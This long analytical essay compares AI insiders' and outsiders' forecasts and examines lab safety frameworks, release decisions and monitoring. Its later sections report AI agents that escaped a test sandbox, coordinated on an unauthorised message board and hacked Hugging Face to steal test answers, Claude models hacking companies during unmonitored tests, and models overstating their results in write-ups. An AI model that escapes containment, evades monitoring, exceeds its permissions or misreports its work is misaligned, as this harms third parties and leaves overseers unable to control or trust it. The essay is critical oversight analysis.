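The public's 39% is also uncertain, because it excludes US adults who answered "don't know". Between 12% and 21% did so, depending on the question. Including them lowers the figure to between 31% and 34% of everyone asked. Staff could skip a question but had no "don't know" option, which may have pushed some who were unsure into naming a date.

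The Forecasting Research Institute asked about something much broader in the best-known survey of outside experts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It regularly questions AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and industry leaders, as well as members of the public and superforecasters, who have exceptional records at predicting events. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, covers a round that ran from 20 April to 11 May.

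The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

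People who quote the 2050 figure usually leave out the assumption that AGI comes this century. Under the same assumption, experts put a 25% chance on AGI by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by the 80% chance that AGI comes this century gives about a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050, though this is a rough calculation because the figures are medians. The overall chance passes 50% only in the late 2050s.

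The question depends on whether most panelists will agree that AGI exists, so they also had to forecast each other's judgments. Some might expect AGI to arrive years before most of the panel agrees that it has. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* previously found an error involving a question of this type, and the institute revised both the post and the report behind it.

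| Who answered | When (2026) | Milestone | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff (1,334 replies) | 9–12 August | AI able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% expect it |
| US adults (10,980, half of them asked about 2030) | 11–23 August | The same | 39% expect it |
| LEAP experts | 20 April–11 May | Most panelists agree AGI exists, assuming they do before 2100 | Median 2050 |
| LEAP superforecasters | 20 April–11 May | The same | Median 2047 |

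### Staff surveys in system cards

Labs also survey small groups of staff for their system cards, the documents they publish with new models. They usually ask how much faster people work with AI. In the card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic reported a median speed-up of about two times among the heaviest users on its staff and a mean of more than three, which suggests that a few people claimed much larger gains than the rest.

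METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that a similar staff survey, on model use, provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticised the sample size, the coarse questions and Anthropic's framing of them. It also cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

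People can misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. In a METR experiment published in July 2025, experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. AI tools have improved a lot since then, so the 19% figure is out of date, but there is less reason to think that people have become better at judging their own speed.

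A questionnaire's design can also distort the answers. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, an earlier staff questionnaire, first asks for the employee's name and later asks what percentage of their work involved AI tools twelve months ago. Few people could remember that accurately, and employees who have given their names may be reluctant to write that the company's main product hardly helps.

### Why the numbers can't be subtracted

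These figures don't show that Anthropic's staff are 52 percentage points more confident than the public, or that they expect AGI twenty years before the experts do.

The 52-point gap between the shares of staff and the public who expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 could come from a much smaller gap in how likely they think it is. Someone who puts the chance at 55% and someone who puts it at 99% would both say they expect it. Suppose, for illustration, that individual estimates in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points. Then 91% of the staff would put the chance above 50% if their average estimate was about 70%, and 39% of the public would if theirs was about 46%, a difference of 24 points. With a narrower spread, the gap between the averages would be smaller.

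Comparing the staff with the LEAP experts works less well. Anthropic asked about one kind of achievement and its result is a percentage of people, while the Forecasting Research Institute asked about every desk job, with a limit on cost, and its result is a year. Someone could consistently expect a Nobel-level discovery in 2029 and the institute's version of AGI in 2050, because AI might produce a great result in chemistry long before it could outperform a good divorce lawyer at nearly all of the lawyer's desk work. The LEAP panel also includes people from industry, so not all of its members are outsiders.

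Surveys about whether AI will be good or bad don't measure how quickly people expect it to advance. Several of the insiders covered here expect very fast progress and dread it. Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center told Robert Wiblin, in an interview about Pew's polling, that AI experts are far more optimistic than the public, which is wary. The LEAP results show a similar gap, with 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public expecting AI to have a positive effect on the US over the next twenty years.

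To measure the gap properly, someone would have to ask a random sample of lab staff the institute's AGI question, word for word, and have them answer with probabilities.

### Four explanations of the gap

Staff may know more than outsiders. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Anthropic was also writing more code per person and closing more sales per salesperson. People who see this every day have a reason to expect more of it. Sacher and colleagues found that 59% of staff said AI cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work.

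If better information explains the gap, outsiders should move towards the staff's view when they see more of what the staff see, and there is some sign that they have. Morning Consult repeated the survey with 7,613 US adults from 17 to 24 September, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and announced the Navier–Stokes proof. The share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 rose from 39% to 44%. The increase is larger than chance would usually produce in samples this large, but it closes only a tenth of the gap.

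Outside forecasters have also raised their estimates of AI's importance, superforecasters most of all. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average rose by only 0.07.

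According to 박정환, staff and the public gave similar answers about what AI can already do, which fits this explanation less well. If staff were drawing on knowledge of secret models, they should have rated today's AI more highly. Perhaps they were thinking only of released models, or perhaps their advantage is in knowing how fast AI is improving.

Self-selection is the obvious rival explanation. People who doubt that AI is about to change everything are less likely to apply to Anthropic, and probably less likely to stay. Polling recruits in their first week, before they have seen anything confidential, would test this. If 91% of them already expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, that belief would not have come from working there.

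Colleagues can also persuade each other. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) summarises a Washington Post article on how Dario Amodei leads his workforce through essays, long memos and twice-monthly talks, which employees jokingly call "Dario Vision Quests". If staff get their expectations this way, new recruits should start with views closer to the public's and become more confident over time, even in departments that rarely use unreleased models. Breaking down the staff survey by department and length of service would help test this.

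The survey gives some evidence that staff think about AI in some of the same ways as everyone else. In both groups, people who expected AI to take over more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. But staff expected AI to take over far more of their work, with over half thinking it would be able to do at least 80% of their current job by 2030, compared with 5% of US workers.

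Different definitions can't explain much of the gap within Anthropic's survey, because both groups answered the same question. But "Nobel-level" is open to interpretation. There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, so people might reasonably disagree about whether the Navier–Stokes proof would count. Researchers could test this by showing both groups a list of past discoveries and saying which ones qualify. If different interpretations were causing the gap, it would shrink. The difference in milestones may, however, account for most of the apparent disagreement between Anthropic's staff and the LEAP experts.

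The remaining explanation is that insiders have a financial interest in what they say. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic as a $1 trillion public company, and employees who own shares gain if investors believe its models will soon do Nobel-level work. If this interest drove what insiders say, they should be most bullish when investors are listening, more cautious in private, and less bullish after selling their shares. Almost no one outside the company can check these predictions, but METR compared a public Anthropic document with its private version.

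### The outsiders' own record

Outside forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress on several questions about what AI could do, which is a reason to check their record before treating them as the neutral standard. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 80 experts and 89 superforecasters for a tournament. According to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. AI systems did so in July 2025. The Brier scores for these two forecasts are about 0.95 and 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible.

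The first LEAP report has fared better. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. This happened in less than a year. The experts were right that it would probably happen, which gives them a respectable Brier score of 0.16. But if the 60% is spread evenly over fifteen years, they gave it only about a 4% chance of happening in the first year.

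Murphy and colleagues also found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of lab leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. Events haven't yet settled that disagreement. The misses in mathematics suggest that narrow, well-defined achievements may come somewhat sooner than outsiders forecast. They are weaker evidence about the 2050 date, since a system could win every mathematics prize and still fail the institute's test because of one occupation.

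### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Measurement is a better check on insiders than surveys, which record beliefs. The most thorough attempt so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the work from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

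METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models around twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

Most of the published evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

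When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make part of the apparent jump an artefact, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. This uncertainty matters because 1.9 would be a remarkable speed-up, not just a noticeable one like 1.4.

METR also guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace of progress rose from 1 to 2, for example, AI's help would account for 0.8 of the increase, and things such as extra computing power and staff would account for the rest.

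A doubling is a lot, but much less than the activity inside Anthropic might suggest. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that engineers' code submissions increased fivefold in six months, and the agents' ratio of six hours to one sounds even more dramatic. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving a personal view that some colleagues dispute, has modelled why more code need not speed up research equally. Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time, and every experiment also needs a fixed amount of thinking and waiting. Then even if code took no time to write, the researcher could only run twice as many experiments. If people submit five times as much code, much of it must be code they wouldn't have bothered to write before.

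In this case, insiders estimated more progress than the measurements showed. Staff who judge progress by how much their agents produce will tend to overestimate it.

### What Anthropic withheld, and what it understated

Readers cannot check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR, Anthropic said the confidential details might speed up its competitors. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions and disclose that material had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

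The explanation is plausible, since competitors would want to copy a method that doubles the pace of research, but anyone with something embarrassing to hide could offer the same explanation. METR did see the evidence and wrote that much of it was open to several interpretations, so a reader with full access might still not have reached a firm answer. For now the estimate rests on the judgement of METR, which is not fully independent of the industry. It acknowledges that its research depends on access and free model use provided by the labs.

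METR was still willing to criticise Anthropic. In August the public version of Anthropic's risk report said that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

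The public sentence was arguably true, since 1.97 is less than 2. But a reader would have thought Anthropic was well below the threshold, when Anthropic knew it might be above it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

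Here the insiders publicly described less progress than the measurements showed, although their private account was close to the measurements. That counts against the simple financial explanation that a company always talks up its progress. Companies also have reasons to understate progress, because admitting they have crossed a threshold invites awkward questions about safeguards. The case also supports the explanation that insiders have better information, since METR's staff, who were outsiders, reached an estimate close to Anthropic's private one after seeing the internal data.

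### A threshold met by expectation

On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It did so in an amended S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public. Under Anthropic's safety policy, the threshold applies if the company observes or expects a large enough speed-up. Anthropic said it was relying on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than what it had observed from current models.

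This is therefore a forecast, though headlines could easily present it as a finding. By Anthropic's own account it goes beyond the evidence, though perhaps not far beyond, given that METR thought the July models might already have qualified.

Basing a safety policy on expectations is sensible, since safeguards that arrive after the danger are of little use. But it makes the statement harder to check, because if progress slows next year, Anthropic can say that it was being careful. Investors can also take the statement to mean that the company's research is about to get much faster. Readers can treat it as Anthropic's stated expectation in November 2026 until the company reports a speed-up it has observed.

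### Google DeepMind's two accounts

By contrast, Google DeepMind said in October that it had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The lab's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, but the lab attributed this to extra computing power and organisational investment.

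In this case AI wrote most of the code and the research went no faster, so forecasts like Amodei's on code could come true without research speeding up.

In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, as reported in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two accounts may be compatible. AI could be doing much of the work while progress stays on its old trend, if each improvement is harder to find than the last. Things may also have changed between October and the interview, or Kavukcuoglu may have been speaking loosely. The October account is supported by numbers and deserves more weight until the lab publishes a newer reading of its index.

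Google DeepMind and Anthropic may be progressing at different speeds, but they also use different indices, and a company's own index depends partly on what it chooses to count. Until someone with METR's level of access does the same work at Google DeepMind, the contrast between the two companies at most suggests a difference in speed.

### Time horizons

METR also measures models directly. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026), METR reported that horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The best public model had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

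These results favour the insiders. In the spring, the LEAP panel forecast the longest task that a model would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. This standard is stricter than 50% and gives shorter times. Experts said 3.4 hours and superforecasters 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The median expert expected the figure to reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. If the figure has kept doubling every 3.6 months since May, it is already around twelve hours, though this extrapolates from the 50% trend.

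The horizons also give some outside support to OpenAI's claim to have an automated research intern, which includes being able to do tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Twenty-seven hours is a little over three working days. But the model fails half the time on tasks of that length, and METR's tasks, unlike a lot of research, have answers that a program or an examiner can check.

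### Epoch AI's test of invention

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested more open-ended work. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (7 October 2026), it asked models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently devised and the models had not seen. The models could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results.

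METR found that AI speeds up people who already know what they want to try, while Epoch AI found that two strong models couldn't come up with the main idea. Anyone who believes that AI is about to run research by itself has to explain this result. Insiders who speak of recursive self-improvement as though it were already well under way are claiming more than the measurements show.

The test was harsh in that Epoch AI compared the models with a human idea that had worked, which most human researchers with the same budget would presumably also have failed to find. It also covered only one method. Epoch AI tried two newer models, which did better without fully solving the task, but their training data already included the human method. A fair repeat would need a method that was unpublished until after the models' training ended, and lab staff are the people most likely to have one.

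## How a release decision is made and where objections enter

When deciding whether to release a new model, labs also use the tests that help outsiders judge forecasts. Each of the biggest labs has a safety framework, a published policy stating which capabilities trigger which safeguards and who decides. When an insider accuses a company of ignoring its own process, outsiders can partly check the claim by reading what the company promised, which is often less than people assume.

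### From training to release at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm, which the company defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability that could cause such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold if it makes an existing danger significantly worse, and the Critical threshold if it creates an unprecedented one.

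Before a release, OpenAI staff run automated tests and compare the results with warning scores they set beforehand. They test a version of the model that almost never refuses, to find out what someone could get from it after defeating its safeguards. The results go into a Capabilities Report. A tester who thinks the results understate the danger can say so there, because OpenAI asks for any observations that affect how to interpret them.

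The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across OpenAI. The group can accept the scores or ask for slower work, such as a laboratory study or an outside evaluation. If a model crosses a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protection against each, and the remaining risk. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient.

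The group can't stop a release. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive picks, makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. Management can also decide without the group, which in OpenAI's words "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". Management appoints the members for one-year terms and also appoints the chair, who has the last word within the group. A member who keeps objecting could therefore lose their seat after a year, though that doesn't mean OpenAI has ever used its power this way.

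The board has more authority. OpenAI (2025) said in an update on its voluntary commitments for the Paris AI summit that the board's Safety and Security Committee could delay a release until the company had resolved safety concerns. Under the framework, the committee can also demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision.

| Step | Who can object | What OpenAI promises to record | Who can override the objection |
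|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Testers, and outside experts if OpenAI consults them | The Capabilities Report | Safety Advisory Group |
| Safeguards review | Members of the group | The group's decision and reasoning | The group's chair, then the chief executive |
| Final decision | The group, or any employee who thinks OpenAI is breaking the policy | For major releases, published reasons, which OpenAI may redact | The chief executive, subject to the board |
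| Board review | Directors | Nothing specific | The board as a whole |

OpenAI does not promise to record a minority view within the group, or why the chief executive rejected the group's advice, unless that is part of the published reasons. Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation. So if a former employee says that "the safety people objected", it helps to ask whether they objected in a report to the group. If they did, a document should exist, and other staff may have seen a summary of the outcome. An objection made only in a meeting may have left no record.

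The company also judges how much protection is enough. A critique titled *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* fairly objects that OpenAI mostly doesn't specify how sure it must be that a safeguard works, so the policy "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI also allows itself to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that this adds little to the overall risk and announce the change, and it must remain more protective than the competitor.

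In May 2026 OpenAI added a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet new laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) described the older policy as still the foundation. The *Frontier Governance Framework* also requires the company to write down why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might change that. This written justification could matter a great deal in a later dispute, because the company will have given its reasons before anyone knew how the release would turn out. The new policy also sets a much lower threshold for catastrophe than the older one, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

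### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Until February 2026, Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, contained the firmest promise in the industry, that Anthropic would stop training more powerful models if it couldn't make them safe enough. Anthropic then dropped its commitment to stop even if its competitors didn't. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping alone wouldn't help anyone. The policy now centres on the risk reports that METR has reviewed, in which Anthropic has to argue every few months that the overall danger from its models is acceptable.

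At Anthropic, a release needs the agreement of both the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, an executive who oversees the policy. On paper, this gives the officer more power than anyone on OpenAI's advisory group. But Kaplan, who took the post in 2024, co-founded the company and is hardly an independent check on it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can choose directors, mainly have a right to see the reasoning and be consulted. Staff can report a suspected breach anonymously.

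METR's published reviews are unusual because they make an outsider's objections public. If an Anthropic employee had made METR's complaint about how the company described its research speed-up, people outside the company might never have heard about it.

Under its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind checks whether its models have reached "critical capability levels". The framework's last substantial revision in the public record used here was in September 2025. The company sets alert thresholds below those levels to give staff time to prepare. Once a model reaches a critical level, staff write a safety case, an argument that the safeguards reduce the risk enough, and a corporate governance body has to approve it before release. Google names several internal councils that oversee this work, but it doesn't name a single executive who decides or explain what happens to dissenting opinions.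 An outsider would therefore find it harder to establish who overruled whom there than at either of the other two companies.

### Models that only staff use

The frameworks differ in how much they cover models before release. OpenAI applies its Preparedness Framework to agents that only staff use if those agents are a substantial advance. A model at the High level for cybersecurity needs protection against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use, and one at the Critical level needs safeguards even during development. Google DeepMind has required safety cases for some large-scale internal uses since 2025, mainly where a model could speed up AI research. Anthropic's risk reports also cover internal models.

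The newer legal rules are narrower. OpenAI's governance framework covers internal use only "in some cases", for the risk that a model gets around oversight. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that Europe's rules may not apply to the internal model that OpenAI holds mainly responsible for that attack.

Testing is a particular weakness because a lab that wants to know how well a model can hack has good reason to switch off the safeguards that would make it refuse. The lab is then running its most capable model with the least protection and relying on the test environment to contain it. Gioino (2026) reports in *We can't trust them completely* that Anthropic's Claude models hacked three companies during tests while running without the monitoring that Anthropic uses on public versions. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank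 GovAI, told reporters that models inside the labs "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing".

The public also learns less about this stage. The section on internal deployment in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) takes up less than a page. The card does have more than 25 pages on whether people and programs can follow the model's reasoning, which matters inside the company too.

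### GPT-4 in India

In 2022 OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful new models before users got them. Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing search users in India without that review.

In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, publicly disclosed in the New York Times that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's prior review. He said the board found out from reports of Bing behaving strangely, then did nothing to stop a wider launch. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used GPT-4. After the article appeared, it looked again and confirmed that Bing had mixed in results from an early version of the model, and that the board hadn't reviewed the tests beforehand. A company's withdrawal of its own denial is very strong evidence, even without documents. Here it confirms the missing review,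 but not everything Kokotajlo said about what the board did next.

In *The Optimist*, a 2025 biography of Altman, the journalist Keach Hagey adds that OpenAI's independent directors learned of the breach by accident, when an employee stopped one of them in a corridor after a six-hour board meeting. Neither Altman nor Brockman had mentioned it during the meeting. The episode was among the directors' grievances before they dismissed Altman in 2023.

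Microsoft broke the rule, though the test was small and nobody has shown that it did serious harm. If OpenAI's executives knew about the test by the time of the meeting, their failure to tell the board is more damaging to OpenAI than the breach itself, because the power to overrule a release is of little use to a board that hears about the release from someone in the corridor.

### GPT-4o's week of testing

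OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, five months after it published the first version of its framework. In July the Washington Post reported, largely from unnamed employees, that OpenAI had compressed the safety tests into a single week to keep the launch date. The company had invited staff to a launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. An anonymous member of the testing team said the team had finished the tests, but that this was not the best way to work. An OpenAI spokeswoman replied that the company "didn't cut corners", but accepted that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

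The two sides don't really contradict each other. OpenAI's 2023 framework required it to test and score the model but set no minimum time, so OpenAI could do everything in a frantic week and still follow the rules. In the system card it published that August, OpenAI rated GPT-4o a medium risk for persuasion, just over the line from low, and a medium rating allowed release. So, at least on the public evidence, the Post's sources described a rule that was too weak. Whether a week was long enough is a matter of judgement, and the testers' view deserves more weight than the spokeswoman's.

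OpenAI did not set a minimum testing period to fix this. Under its 2025 framework, it relies more on automated tests, which it says it needs to keep up with a faster pace of releases. It also removed persuasion from the framework, saying the risk doesn't fit its definition of severe harm, and now handles it through usage rules and monitoring. Both changes can reasonably be defended, but a safety employee who wanted to object to a repeat of May 2024 would still have no required testing period to cite.

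### The Superalignment promise

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. The company called the effort Superalignment and promised it 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over the next four years.

Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that the team had never come close to receiving that share and that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. Leike, who had just resigned, wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". He didn't give a figure, but he led the team and made the claim under his own name, which makes the anonymous account much easier to believe.

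It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke its promise. The 20% referred to the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023, so it became a shrinking share of the total as the company bought more chips. OpenAI gave no schedule for the four years, which end in July 2027, so it could have meant 5% a year or almost everything in 2027. OpenAI also promised the computing power to the alignment problem rather than to the team, so it could count alignment work that other groups have done since. Outsiders can't check without a running total from the company.

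The promise was worded loosely enough that OpenAI could disappoint the people who received it without clearly breaking it. Under a useful promise, the team would have received a fixed amount every quarter and had someone to complain to when it didn't arrive.

OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024, within days of both its leaders leaving, and said it was integrating the work more deeply into its other research. Its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for AGI, closed that October. OpenAI created Mission Alignment, a team of six or seven people, in September 2024 and closed it in February 2026, describing the closure as a routine reorganisation.

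None of these closures broke a safety framework, because no framework obliges OpenAI to keep a particular team. Moving safety researchers closer to the people who build models might give them more influence. It might also leave nobody whose main job is to object. Readers can't tell which happened from news of a closure alone. They would need figures for staff and computing power before and after it. Pachocki's group, for one, has kept publishing serious alignment work.

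### Models that labs held back

Labs sometimes hold models back even when their written rules don't require it. In April 2026 Anthropic decided against a general release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was exceptionally good at finding security flaws. It gave access only to a limited group of companies and organisations that could use the model to repair their software. Anthropic wrote at the time that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required this. The company gave up the revenue from selling its best model to everyone, though the decision also brought it enormous publicity, and a cynic could call it good advertising. Anthropic's executives chose to go further than the rules required, and other executives could have released the model without breaking any.

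OpenAI's framework played a larger part in its delay of GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, a conclusion it had come to the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring the model wherever it worked as an agent. By 1 September OpenAI was sure, and *Path to Astra* describes Astra as the first model the company has placed at the Critical level. The same day, Fried (2026) reported the limits on access to Astra's cyber tools in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*. The general release followed two days later.

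OpenAI went from its first public warning to a general release in just under four weeks. Under its framework, it must halt development at the Critical level "until we have specified safeguards and security controls" that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI writes that standard and decides when its safeguards are good enough. In April 2025 it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but on 18 August 2026 it still described the update as something it would do.

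The process slowed a very valuable product, which is more than many critics expected. Someone who thinks four weeks was too short disagrees with OpenAI's judgement, since the company had never committed to a longer period.

### Whether OpenAI's policy called for a pause in July

The Hugging Face incident began as a routine internal test of how well two OpenAI models could hack. OpenAI says in its technical report that it had disabled some safeguards so the results would reflect the models' true abilities. The models got out of their closed environment, attacked OpenAI's research systems and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. An internal research model did much of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

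Two METR employees and a Redwood Research contractor investigated separately and found that the agents had coordinated for several days on an unauthorised message board (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Jackson and Ford put the number of agents on the board at around 1,200, of which about 700 joined the attack (*The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, 2026).

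OpenAI's framework required a halt at the Critical level. A model reaches that level in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carry out a new kind of attack from start to finish against well-defended targets, given only a general goal. Several safety experts told Nolan in July that the models appeared to have met this definition. Tyler Johnson, who runs the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought so on a plain reading, but pointed out that nobody knew whether the flaws in this attack covered "all severity levels". OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about whether the models were Critical, and said it was conducting a review.

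The incident doesn't clearly satisfy the part of the definition about many critical systems. It fits the part about a new attack from a general goal much better, although people could argue about how new the attack was and how well defended Hugging Face had been. If OpenAI had asked in July whether it could *rule out* the Critical level for the internal model, as it did for Astra a few weeks later, it is hard to see how it could have said yes. OpenAI's May governance framework had also described treating a model as over a threshold when the company couldn't rule that out.

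OpenAI has never said that it rated the internal model Critical, and if Astra was the first model to receive that rating, then the internal model never received it. The halt depends on that rating, which OpenAI itself decides. On any cautious reading, the policy probably called for a pause, but it could not force one because OpenAI could leave the rating undecided while it investigated.

A related dispute had started in February over GPT-5.3-Codex, the first OpenAI model at the High level for cybersecurity. Critics said the company had skipped the required protections against misbehaviour in internal use. OpenAI replied that these applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, which it said this one hadn't been shown to do. The framework's wording supports the critics, because it requires the protections for any model at the High level in large-scale internal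 use and mentions long-range autonomy only in the neighbouring description of the risk. OpenAI couldn't make the same argument in July, when the agents had worked on their own for days.

### The warning in May

OpenAI could have acted before any of this happened. According to Jackson and Ford, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board in late May. Constantin reports that OpenAI saw models escaping their sandbox that month and let the evaluation run. In early July the agents compromised an internal system badly enough to cause an outage.

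OpenAI had promised in its framework to review its safeguards if it found reasonable evidence that they weren't working as expected. Agents leaving a closed test seems like such evidence. The company has since acknowledged that acting on the earlier signals could have prevented the breach, and it is centralising its incident response, which suggests that the people who saw the warning were not in close enough contact with the people who could stop the work.

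It is not known whether anyone asked for the test to stop in May, or who refused if they did. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's report contains essentially no reasoning by its employees. Without that reasoning, outsiders can't tell whether the team saw the danger and was overruled, or thought the messages were a curiosity and never objected. An employee who was there could settle this by producing a dated message.

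### What OpenAI stopped and what it changed

After the attack, OpenAI immediately paused research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, according to its post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026). It restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly. It also stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it published the post, as were a significant number of jobs involving Astra.

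Other Astra training and testing continued under the new controls. The slowdown was serious and expensive, but it fell short of the halt to development that the framework prescribes at the Critical level, and OpenAI presented it as voluntary.

The company also strengthened the isolation of its tests and extended its monitoring. Before the incident, it had monitored the internal uses and training runs it considered most dangerous, but not every run in which a model used tools. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. This monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. OpenAI concluded in its technical report that the protections it already used on public products would have recognised the attack as unsafe, but it had no rule requiring their use during tests.

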